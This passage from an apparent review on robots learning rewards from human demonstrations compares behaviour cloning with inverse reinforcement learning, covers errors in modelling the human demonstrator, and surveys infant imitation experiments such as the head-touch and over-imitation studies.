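| Behaviour cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL, copied policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| AIRL, copied policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| AIRL, new policy trained on its reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL, copied policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| BC-IRL, new policy trained on its reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |

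The cloned policy generalised to some extent, succeeding on 56 per cent of goals in the 40 cm cube, although only about 13 per cent of those goals lay where the demonstrations had gone. Both inferred rewards did much better in that cube. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward no longer did better than cloning, while BC-IRL's still closed more than half of the gap between cloning and a perfect score.

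As in the maze, the policies trained on a reward practised in the new setting and the copied policies didn't, which may explain some of the gain in the middle column. Practice can't explain the last column, because the policy trained on AIRL's reward had the same practice and did no better than cloning. When the experimenters excluded the original region, the results for the largest cube were similar, with 78 per cent for BC-IRL's reward, 34 per cent for AIRL's and 39 per cent for cloning.

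Further training on a poor reward can damage a copied skill. With goals just outside the original region, AIRL's copied policy succeeded 74 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent after further training on AIRL's own reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the same reward did almost perfectly, so the drop probably reflects how the training interacted with the old policy as well as the reward.

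More demonstrations of the same kind made little difference. When the number rose from five to 100, the success rate in the largest cube went from 69 to 76 per cent with BC-IRL's reward, well within the variation between runs, and from 42 to 38 per cent with AIRL's. In a separate test with a three-fingered robot, BC-IRL had only one demonstration, but policies trained on its reward still ended about half as far from new goals as those trained on AIRL's.

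The evidence is weaker for the case most like the mug example. Szot and colleagues repeated the point experiment with an obstacle between the starting area and the centre. From new starting positions, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended an average of 0.79 from the goal, with a spread of 0.65 between runs. Exact maximum entropy averaged 0.83, which is not a real difference, and AIRL did worse than both at 1.42. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than the one BC-IRL learned. The test also changed only the point's starting position and left the obstacle in place.

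BC-IRL supports inferring a reward more than it supports modelling the human. It looks for a reward that leads the robot's own learning algorithm to act like the demonstrator, and it does not model the demonstrator as noisily rational. If a person and the algorithm respond differently to the same reward, BC-IRL may find a reward that trains the robot well but does not describe what the person wants.

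### Newer rewards and newer copiers

Later work has kept both sides of the comparison moving. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) combines a learned reward with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The reward scores predicted situations by how much they resemble the expert's, and the robot plans toward high scores. On 12 manipulation problems from three benchmarks, this beat a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. (A diffusion policy is a form of behaviour cloning that produces actions by refining random noise step by step.)

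This is a strong result against plain cloning, but it mostly concerns recovery from mistakes. The world model also learns from the robot's own attempts, and it is accurate only near situations that the expert or the robot has visited. The reward for resembling the expert is similar to the one in the pendulum experiment. When the laptop moves, this reward gives the robot no obvious reason to prefer a path that the expert never took.

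*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) averages all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, instead of committing to a single peculiar one, and plans with that average in the new setting. The average is taken under a prior that favours none of the rewards, and it has a simple formula for three common models of human behaviour. This is a sensible default when the robot has no other information, but the robot can't determine from the average whether the person was avoiding something or acting out of habit.

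The form of the reward matters on physical robots too. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, used learned rewards to improve π0, a large neural policy trained mainly on demonstrations. Their reward model, Robometer, uses a video of an attempt to estimate progress from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the robot learned from this estimate and a person's judgement of whether the task had succeeded.

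In a cup-stacking task, π0 succeeded in 45 per cent of 20 trials without further training, but in only 5 per cent, or one trial, after training with the original Robometer reward. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the reward model gave about half the maximum score before the robot had moved anything. It was scoring how the scene looked instead of what the robot had done. In a pouring task, the same model gave a failed attempt 0.77 because the cup had moved in the usual way, while a human judge gave it 0.4.

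Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, in which the right appearance and the right outcome usually occur together. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues therefore added failures to the training data from four sources: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, π0's own failed attempts, videos of a person failing by hand, and simulated failures. Across three tasks, the average success rate after training rose from 40 per cent with the original reward to between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on the source. Operator-guided failures produced the highest rate, but the cheaper videos and simulations produced similar results.

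In the mug example, a useful failure would be a low-scoring attempt in which the laptop has moved and the mug follows the familiar arc over it. That failure would separate the arc from its purpose, which successful demonstrations in one scene can't do. The experiment didn't test such rearrangements. Its failures came from the same tasks on which the robot then trained, so the gains show that the rewards became more accurate on those tasks, but not that they transfer to new scenes.

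Robots that copy demonstrations without inferring a reward can also benefit from having the target and obstacles identified for them. In *ObstaDiff*, Wang, Yao and Jawed (2026) trained a diffusion policy for cluttered greenhouses. Before the policy chooses a movement, another part of the system divides the scene into the target, the obstacles and the background. In 61 trials on a real robot, the policy succeeded 75 per cent of the time and hit an obstacle in 8 per cent of trials, better than the other imitation methods in the comparison.

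The greenhouse robot copied demonstrations and still worked in clutter, because its designers had separated the obstacles from the rest of the picture. The cup-stacking robot used a learned reward and performed worse in clutter, because the reward responded to cups that happened to be in view. An inferred reward transfers only if its form excludes what was specific to the demonstrations, whether that is an action, a path or a detail of the scene. The researchers achieved this by restricting the reward, changing how they trained it or adding examples of failure. None of them found a way to use successful demonstrations in a single scene to identify which details to exclude.

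## Experiments that vary the model of the human

The robot experiments so far changed the form of the reward but mostly kept the same model of the person. The misspecification theorems cover only the worst-case damage a wrong model can do. Researchers have studied more ordinary cases by simulating people whose habits they control, or by telling real people what to aim for, and then giving the robot a wrong model of how those people choose.

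### A car that has to predict a driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), studies how much a model of the human helps a simulated car. The car has its own reward function and doesn't copy anyone. It uses the human model only to predict what another driver will do. The study therefore tests whether a model of what people want predicts their actions in new situations better than a pattern fitted to their behaviour. It doesn't test which kind of robot would better perform a demonstrated task.

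The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, behind two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. A human driver follows in the middle or left lane. If the car waits for the driver to pass, it loses time. It does better to move into the left lane in front of the driver, who will then slow down and make room. To plan this, the car has to predict how the driver will react to its moves.

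The simulated driver plans five steps ahead, aiming to avoid the other car, keep to the middle of a lane, move forward, steer and accelerate gently, and stay on the road. It is also given the robot's plan in advance, which is unrealistic but avoids an infinite regress in which each car has to predict the other's predictions.

Swamy and colleagues compared three learners:

- The reward learner assumes that the driver works in exactly this way, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find how much each concern counts.
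- The black box is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan.
- The direct learner has no model of the driver. It learns a policy for the robot car by trial and error.

The reward learner and the black box used the same kind of planner, and both were first trained on recordings of the driver alone on the road. At that stage they made very similar predictions, but the reward learner already merged in front of the driver while the black box waited. The reward learner modelled the driver as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake for a merging car. The black box predicted that the robot's moves would have almost no effect on the driver, because its training data had no examples of the driver reacting to anything.

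Next, both learners received recordings of the driver near a car that held a constant speed. The reward learner improved, but the black-box network still didn't learn to merge. The other car had only mildly influenced the driver in these recordings, and the network couldn't extrapolate from that to a driver making room for a merge.

Training the black-box model on data from the car's own driving didn't help either. The car never tried to merge, so the data contained no examples of the driver making room. Unlike the program in Bagnell's racing game, the car had no teacher to supply the right action.

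The black box succeeded only when the researchers added recordings of a car that followed the best possible plan, which they could compute because they had programmed the driver. Even then it needed about ten times as much data as the reward learner. A real robot would have no such recordings, though Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might work instead. The direct learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still did much worse, partly because it had no model of the car's physics and could not plan ahead.

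This was the best case for the reward learner, since its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. Much of its lead came from knowledge the engineers had built in that drivers avoid collisions. Swamy and colleagues concede that the reward learner would have got stuck as the black box did if it had had a different starting point and data in which the driver never reacted to another car.

### Drivers who break the assumption

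Swamy and colleagues wrote eight other drivers to make the reward learner's assumptions wrong. The first can't see cars in its blind spots, the second swerves away as soon as the robot angles slightly toward its lane, and the third looks only one step ahead. The fourth minds cars in front and behind more than cars alongside, and the fifth dislikes having a car in its blind spot. The sixth has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning. The seventh, a panicking driver, has the same reduced limits and also stops dead when a car is less than two car lengths behind. The eighth is aggressive and tries to stay in front of the robot car.

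The researchers dropped the direct learner from these tests because it had performed much worse than the others. The reward learner did better than the black box at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black box matched the reward learner in most cases but never did better.

The result with the aggressive driver shows why this isn't strong evidence that a wrong model of the human does little harm. The reward learner predicted that this driver would slow down more than it did, so the car merged. The car's planner looks only a short way ahead, and merging was not the best choice over that stretch, although it was over the whole drive. The wrong prediction happened to correct for the planner's short-sightedness. Meanwhile, the black box's reward did not improve as it got more data.

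Swamy and colleagues report this themselves, and warn that in another task the errors could combine badly instead. They expect that a black-box model with enough of the right data would usually perform better eventually. In an earlier version of their task, the robot approached from behind to make the driver change lanes. Almost any wrong prediction still showed the driver moving out of the way, so almost any model produced the right plan. A robot's success at its task can therefore be a poor measure of how accurately it models the person.

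In a final test, the learners trained on the original driver and then met the modified ones without further training.

| New driver | Reward learner | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Slower: plans one step ahead, has weaker controls or panics | Merged, and scored even higher than with the original driver | Predicted badly and scored badly |
| Has blind spots, or tries to stay in front | Did better than the black box | Did worse than the reward learner |
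| Swerves early, or protects its blind spot | About as good as before | About as good as before |

The reward learner transferred better overall, which supports the hope that a model of what people want still predicts well after changes that make a fitted pattern fail. Some of this was again luck, because a slow driver leaves more room, and a model that always expects room to merge will then look good.

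### People who demonstrate in order to teach

The drivers were all programs. Real people may change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them, but the noisily rational formula describes a person who is just doing the task.

The 2016 paper *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, measured this change. In one of its two experiments, 60 people moved across a grid toward a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, and the participants knew which. Some just did the task. Others did it knowing that another person would watch their path and then use what it revealed on a different grid.

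Teachers revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. They looped back over safe colours to show that these were safe. After first reaching a coloured tile, teachers stayed on coloured tiles for 87 per cent of their moves, compared with 82 per cent for non-teachers. In the other experiment, which also had 60 participants, the grid had three possible goals. Teachers chose the path that best distinguished their goal from the others in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for non-teachers.

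Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who prefers paths that would convince an observer:

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | path)^α

A larger α means the demonstrator is more intent on teaching. For the mug, teaching might mean an exaggerated swing around the laptop, or a second pass for emphasis. A robot that copied the motion would reproduce the exaggeration, but one that infers a reward may benefit from it, even if it doesn't know the person is teaching. When Ho and colleagues gave the tile demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, it recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths.

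*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that assuming people are teaching can mislead a robot. In the paper's example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement when a path across the grass would be equally good. A person who is just walking would choose the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed, and always if it were forbidden. If the robot began by treating both possibilities as equally likely, it should now think that the grass is forbidden with probability two thirds. If the grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

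Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task is never worse than the opposite mistake. A literal robot assumes that people are just doing the task. By definition, it does at least as well with a person who really is just doing the task as any other robot would, including one that assumes teaching. Also by definition, a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a non-teacher does. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that assumes teaching does with a non-teacher.

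They then tested both robots on Ho and colleagues' tile data. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worse than the literal robot when people were just doing the task. More surprisingly, it had no advantage even when people were trying to teach. The literal robot was still slightly more accurate, though the difference was not significant.

Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The first robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified.

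Making the model better at predicting people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example, adapted here to the desk. Nine people carry mugs past a laptop. Of the three who don't care about the laptop, two go straight and one makes a small detour. Of the six who do care, two make a small detour and four make a wide one.

A model with exactly these proportions predicts people's behaviour best. But if the robot assumes that the two types are equally common, this model gives even odds that someone who makes a small detour cares. A less accurate model, in which two thirds of the people who care make small detours, gives the correct odds of two to one, since two of the three people who made small detours did care. Its error about behaviour cancels the robot's error about how common each type is. A designer who picks the human model that best predicts behaviour could therefore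 end up with worse guesses about what people want.

Taking a teacher literally is the mildest of the errors described in this section, and learners don't need to detect it because it is also the safer default.

### Options the person did not have

Someone sitting at the desk may be able to reach only 10 cm to the side. With the laptop on the line and w = 40, they would like a detour of 20 cm, but 10 cm is the best they can manage. What the robot learns depends on which detours it thinks they could have chosen:

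- If it assumes anything from 0 to 30 cm, it concludes that w = 20, and later passes 10 cm from the laptop even though its own arm could easily leave 20 cm.
- If it knows about the 10 cm limit, it learns only that w is at least 20.
- If it compares the arc only with the straight line, it learns only that w is at least 10.

The first robot is confident in the wrong reward, while the other two favour the right one only weakly. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proves that this pattern holds generally when the person always takes the best available option. A robot that assumes the person has more options than they really do can become certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes they have fewer, at worst it learns nothing.

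Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling at least 75 per cent of the coffee. A robot that believes the person could have kept the cup level may conclude that the person likes spilling coffee. They propose instead comparing each demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of itself, which the person could almost certainly have produced. Those versions spill even more, so the robot infers that the person wanted the cup upright.

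The experimenters tried this with ten students, who steered a seven-jointed robot arm through three tasks and gave three to five demonstrations of each. The tasks were deliberately hard to demonstrate. In one, for example, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The new method came closer to the true reward than a Bayesian method that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and it produced better motions. The group was small and the handicaps were artificial, but being unable to demonstrate what they want with a joystick is a realistic problem for users of assistive robots.

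In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give nearly the opposite advice, to assume that people have many options. They simulated people demonstrating paths across four grids containing lava, and varied both the paths the person could choose from and the paths the robot assumed were available. The table shows the average reward the robot lost by being wrong about the available paths, over 24 cases of each kind. A negative number means the mistake helped.

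| The robot's list of the person's options | Could the person take the best path on either list? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did not matter. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can occur when the person's path is the worst on the robot's list. The robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they want, such as a long path through lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore recommend a longer list, which is more likely to contain a path worse than the demonstration.

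In both studies, the severe errors come from assuming that people had a better option when they didn't. Adding more options protects against this only if some of them are worse than what the person did, and a short list is safe only if the person could have done everything on it. Variations on the person's own path seem the better default when the robot knows little about the person's limits. But a short list can leave the reward uncertain. Earlier, when the list contained no detour wider than the demonstrated one, the best-fitting w had no upper limit. A robot with a short list therefore has to consider a range of possible rewards instead of acting on the single best fit.

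Errors of this kind can occur even when the person has no physical handicap. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, because that is what the word "goal" suggests. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one assumption led to a loss of 0.666.

A robot can easily tell that its list of the person's options is too short if the person does something that isn't on it, but it is much harder to tell that the list is too long. An option the person never had looks the same as one the person rejected.

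### False beliefs about the physics

People can also have every option available but misjudge what each one will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats such a person as acting nearly optimally according to mistaken beliefs about physics. The robot first watches the person do tasks whose purpose it already knows, and infers what beliefs about physics would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions in tasks whose purpose it doesn't know.

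Suppose the robot asks someone to move the mug 25 cm to the right, and the mug always ends up at 20 cm. When the same person later swings 20 cm around the laptop, the robot can interpret this as an attempt at 25 cm, which gives w = 50 instead of 40. Because the robot knows the intended distance in the first task, it can tell a mistake from a preference there, which it could not do from the coffee demonstration alone.

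Several known tasks are better than one, because with only one the program could explain anything the person did by assuming they believe every action leads straight to the target.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only in simulation, on a grid where the simulated person had false beliefs about the effects of moves. A standard maximum causal entropy program, which assumed that the person knew the true effects, failed to learn useful rewards. The same program did well when it used a model of the person's beliefs learned beforehand. A program that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward together did better than random behaviour but much worse than this two-stage method. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that what people want can't be separated from the mistakes they make using behaviour alone.

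In a test with real people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fit a version of the game with slower physics. The program then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft and chose an action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

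This is good evidence that people's false beliefs are systematic enough for a program to learn and use. It is weaker evidence that the program can recover what people want, because the study did not test that and nobody can check the learned beliefs against what the players believed. Failing to detect a false belief can cause a severe error, as the simulation shows, but a few tasks with a known purpose may be enough to reveal the belief.

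### Rewards that depend on a missing feature

In all these cases the person's true reward was among the ones the robot considered. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where it isn't. Suppose there is no laptop on the desk, and the person swings the mug 20 cm to the right to keep it away from a sleeping cat. The robot's only features are the length of the detour and closeness to the laptop, so no value of w can explain the arc.

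A robot that treats β as fixed will still pick the candidate reward that best explains the person's choices, even if every candidate explains them badly. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate β along with the reward. A low β means that the person's choices look almost random under a given reward. If the estimated β is low for every candidate reward, the person probably cares about something that the candidates leave out. The table shows this for the same three detours of 0, 20 and 30 cm.

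| β | Probability of the 20 cm arc, laptop on the line, w = 40 | Probability of the 20 cm arc, no laptop, any w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | Almost 0 |

The arc is most probable at a high β when the laptop is in place, so the robot can trust its explanation of the arc. Without the laptop, the arc is most probable when β is zero, and the robot can stop and ask or keep its earlier beliefs. This comparison works only because the weight on d² is fixed, as before.

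Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right reward with a high β when people were keeping the cup away from the laptop. But β was low for every reward when they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, because the model didn't include distance from the person.

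Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop. It had again mistaken the habit of keeping the cup away from the body for avoidance of the laptop, and a high β doesn't protect against this error. Varied data helped, because demonstrations that avoided the body but passed close to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence.

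The result of the other test was closer to a false alarm. People tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the cup's distance from the table was one of the robot's features. The optimal path drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the right reward clearly.

The same signal can stop a robot from learning the wrong preference when someone corrects it by hand. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body. The push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so a robot with no feature for the person's body learns to stay low. But a sideways push gives a low β because it is an inefficient way to lower the arm; a person who wanted it lower would have pushed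 it straight down.

In a study with 12 people, a robot that used this signal got significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the correction concerned a feature missing from its list. When the feature was on the list, the robot did about as well as one that trusted every correction. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain still doesn't know what the person meant.

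Bobu and colleagues also point out that a low β can't show whether a feature is missing or the human model is wrong. This may not matter much if the robot can stop and ask. A person with a false belief about the physics, or one who loops back over safe tiles to teach, would probably look irrational to a robot that expected neither, and the robot should ask in both cases. The person with the joystick is a harder case. If most of the paths on the robot's list spill less, someone who spills most of the coffee will look as if they are trying to spill it and doing fairly well, so β need not be low.

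## How children copy actions and goals

Someone who watches a colleague carry a mug around a laptop can usually do the same when the laptop is somewhere else, without a second demonstration. People often cite this ability to learn from so little as a reason to build robots that infer purposes. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely argued that one-year-olds already draw systematic inferences about other people's goals and use them when copying. He calls this reasoning the teleological stance. It relates an action to its goal and to the constraints of the situation, and it doesn't require the infant to think about anyone's beliefs or desires. An infant who knows any two of the action, goal and constraints can work out the third by assuming that people act efficiently.

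This is close to the assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that the demonstrator acts optimally. Psychologists disagree about whether infants learn this way, but if they do, the robot methods have a precedent in human learning.

### Mimicry, imitation and emulation

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of copying that look alike. Mimicry is reproducing someone's movements without regard to their purpose. Emulation is learning what happens to the objects and then bringing about the same result by any means. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, by Huang, Heyes and Charman, uses "imitation" in a narrow sense to mean reproducing a behaviour after learning something about the behaviour itself, such as the form of the movement or how it serves the goal.

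A child who mimicked the coffee demonstration would swing the mug to the right even on an empty desk. A child who emulated it would get the mug to the coaster by any route, perhaps over the keyboard. A child who imitated it would swing the mug to the right in order to deliver the coffee.

Emulation sounds like the grasp of purpose that a robot needs, but it can involve much less. As Huang and colleagues point out, a child may learn only what an object can do, for example that a toy comes apart, without learning that anyone wanted it apart. (The sweeping robot's emulation level, which inferred a reward, did more than the psychological term implies.)

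### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. With each of five toys, the adult tried three times to perform an action and failed each time, for instance by missing a prong with a rubber loop. The children then completed the intended acts 80 per cent of the time, about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. Mimicking the adult's movements would have reproduced the failures, and the children who saw only failed attempts had no finished result to copy.

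In a second experiment, mechanical pincers made the same movements as a person who tried and failed to pull a dumbbell apart. Children were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart themselves if they had watched the pincers rather than a person. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds look for goals behind the movements of people but not of machines.

Huang and colleagues suspected that children could work out the intended act from the toys, without thinking about the adult. In a failed attempt, the beads cross the rim of the cup and the loop comes close to the prong, so a child might see what the parts can do. They tested this in two experiments, the first with 40 children aged about 19 months. Some children saw only the starting and finished states of the toys, with a screen hiding the adult's actions. Others, in the second experiment, saw the relevant parts placed next to each other. Within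 20 seconds, both groups completed as many acts as children who had watched a failed attempt or a success. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, the successful demonstration led to more completed acts.

So children can finish the act without reading an intention, though Meltzoff's children may still have read one. The pincers are also harder to explain this way, because they moved the dumbbell much as the person had.

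Later studies have found lower rates. In *I wanna be like you* (2025), 72 children aged 16 to 21 months completed 50 per cent of the acts, and the paper cites rates of 55 and 36 per cent from two other studies of 18-month-olds.

### The head-touch experiment

*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) describes an experiment in which infants watched a cartoon of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, which suggests that the jump surprised them once there was nothing to jump over. Six-month-olds did not show this difference.

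Infants' looking doesn't show whether they will copy an action, so the three researchers turned to a task that Meltzoff had introduced in 1988. An adult leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead, and a week later two thirds of 14-month-olds did the same. This is odd for infants who expect people to act efficiently, because pressing the box with a hand is easier.

In the new version, the adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants, she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands free. For the other 14, she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free copied the head action, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied. These rates come from the 2002 journal article. The conference report gives 75 and 27 per cent, but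 its counts, 9 of 13 and 3 of 14, match the journal's rates.

The infants who didn't copy had not simply forgotten what the adult did. Of the 11 in the second group who didn't copy, six pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling. Every infant in both groups pressed the lamp by hand, including the 12 who also used their heads, nine of whom tried a hand first.

Gergely and colleagues argued that infants who saw that the adult's hands were free assumed she must have a good reason for using her head. The noisily rational formula supports the same inference. Suppose using the head takes 2 points more effort than using a hand, and may or may not have a hidden advantage worth 4 points. With β = 1, an adult whose hands were free would use her head with probability 0.12 if there were no advantage and 0.88 if there were one. An observer who began with even odds and saw her use her head should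 then think an advantage 88 per cent likely. If her hands were occupied and her head was the only option, she would use it either way, so the odds would stay even. On this account, infants avoid the error that robots made in the last section, of treating an option the person never had as one the person had rejected.

### Other explanations of the head-touch result

Harold Bekkering, one of the three original researchers, later proposed a simpler explanation with Markus Paulus and others. Under this explanation, called motor resonance, infants copy an action more readily when it matches the way they move themselves. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend toward the lamp, as the adult with free hands did.

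*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus's group tested this in 2011. Infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, even if each hand was holding down a ball. They copied less when her hands were held in the air or hung free under a buttoned blanket. In a further experiment, the group placed the lamp where infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on their hands, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared.

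Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may not understand buttons, so the adult under the buttoned blanket may have looked as if her hands were occupied. This is a fair point about the button, but it doesn't explain the result when the adult's hands were in the air. Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009), in *The development of rational imitation in 9- and 12-month-old infants*, provide a better argument against motor resonance. They found that 12-month-olds copied selectively when the adult's hands were tied to the table, even though posture alone gave the infants little reason to copy less.

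A third explanation is that the blanket distracts infants. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, replicated the original result and then let another group get used to the blanket. The adult wore it for a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball to the infant because her hands were holding the blanket closed. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, but 73 per cent of these infants copied her. The rational account predicts the opposite, and motor resonance can't explain the result because her hands weren't on the table. Adding a distraction gave weaker evidence. Placing two red smiley faces beside an adult with free hands lowered copying to 53 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

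Two of the original researchers have also revised their account. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that the first version was unfalsifiable as it stood, because it counted both copying and not copying as evidence of rationality. They now argue that eye contact and speech lead infants to expect a lesson. If the adult's hands are free, infants infer that her odd method is part of the lesson. If her hands are occupied with the blanket, that explains the method, and infants learn only that touching the lamp lights it.

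In a study of 69 infants, those who saw an adult use her head copied this more often when her hands were free, but only if she had addressed them. Infants who merely happened to see her showed no such difference, although they watched for a similar length of time. Even so, 13 of these 35 infants used their heads, compared with 15 of the 34 she had addressed, and infants almost never do this unprompted. Communication therefore seems to affect which demonstrations infants copy more than it affects whether they copy at all.

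Only three of the 28 infants touched the lamp with the forehead, while others used the mouth, nose or cheek. The infants had apparently learned to touch the lamp with the head, whereas mimicry would have reproduced the precise movement.

The table shows how many infants used their heads in each study.

| Study | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
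| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, after getting used to the blanket | Not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

The last row is a failed replication. The adult in that study didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants may not have understood why she was holding a blanket. But Heimann and colleagues note that Zmyj's group found selective copying without any spoken cue.

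Paulus (2012) raises a more general objection in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* He argues that rational imitation would require infants to know what another person can do, to reason about their own bodies and to imagine what the person could have done instead. He doubts that they can do any of these. Even at two and a half, children have trouble choosing between a one-handed and a two-handed helper to carry a basket with two handles.

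Several laboratories have found the basic difference, so it is probably real under the original conditions, but its cause is unsettled. Heimann and colleagues cite a review that found support for both the rational and motor accounts and called for a theory that also covers social cues. In continuing research on the motor account, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) constrained 12-month-olds' hands while the infants watched an adult reach for an object.

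### Copying steps that do nothing

People get worse with age at leaving out pointless steps, whereas they should get better if they learned mainly by inferring goals. The best-known evidence is a 2005 study by Horner and Whiten, in which three- and four-year-olds and chimpanzees watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. Some of the steps were useless, such as poking a tool into the upper part of the box when the reward was in the lower part. According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the children copied the useless steps along with the necessary ones, while the chimpanzees went straight for the reward when they could see how the box worked. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that bonobos and orangutans also drop steps they recognise as irrelevant.

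Psychologists call copying useless steps over-imitation. It is weak in infancy. In *I wanna be like you*, 41 per cent of the children copied at least one useless step, but on average they copied only 16 per cent of the useless steps and 89 per cent of the useful ones. Adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

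People over-imitate even when there is no experimenter to please. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo and had an accomplice open it while posing as a visitor. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step, though nobody had taught them or asked them to copy.

Observers may copy useless steps because they mistake them for useful ones. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* points out that even with a transparent box, a step's uselessness may be less obvious to the observer than to the experimenter. Using the same tool for useful and useless steps may add to the confusion, as *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because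 preschoolers also copy steps they have already found unnecessary. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study that attributes this to children treating the steps as the proper way to do the task.

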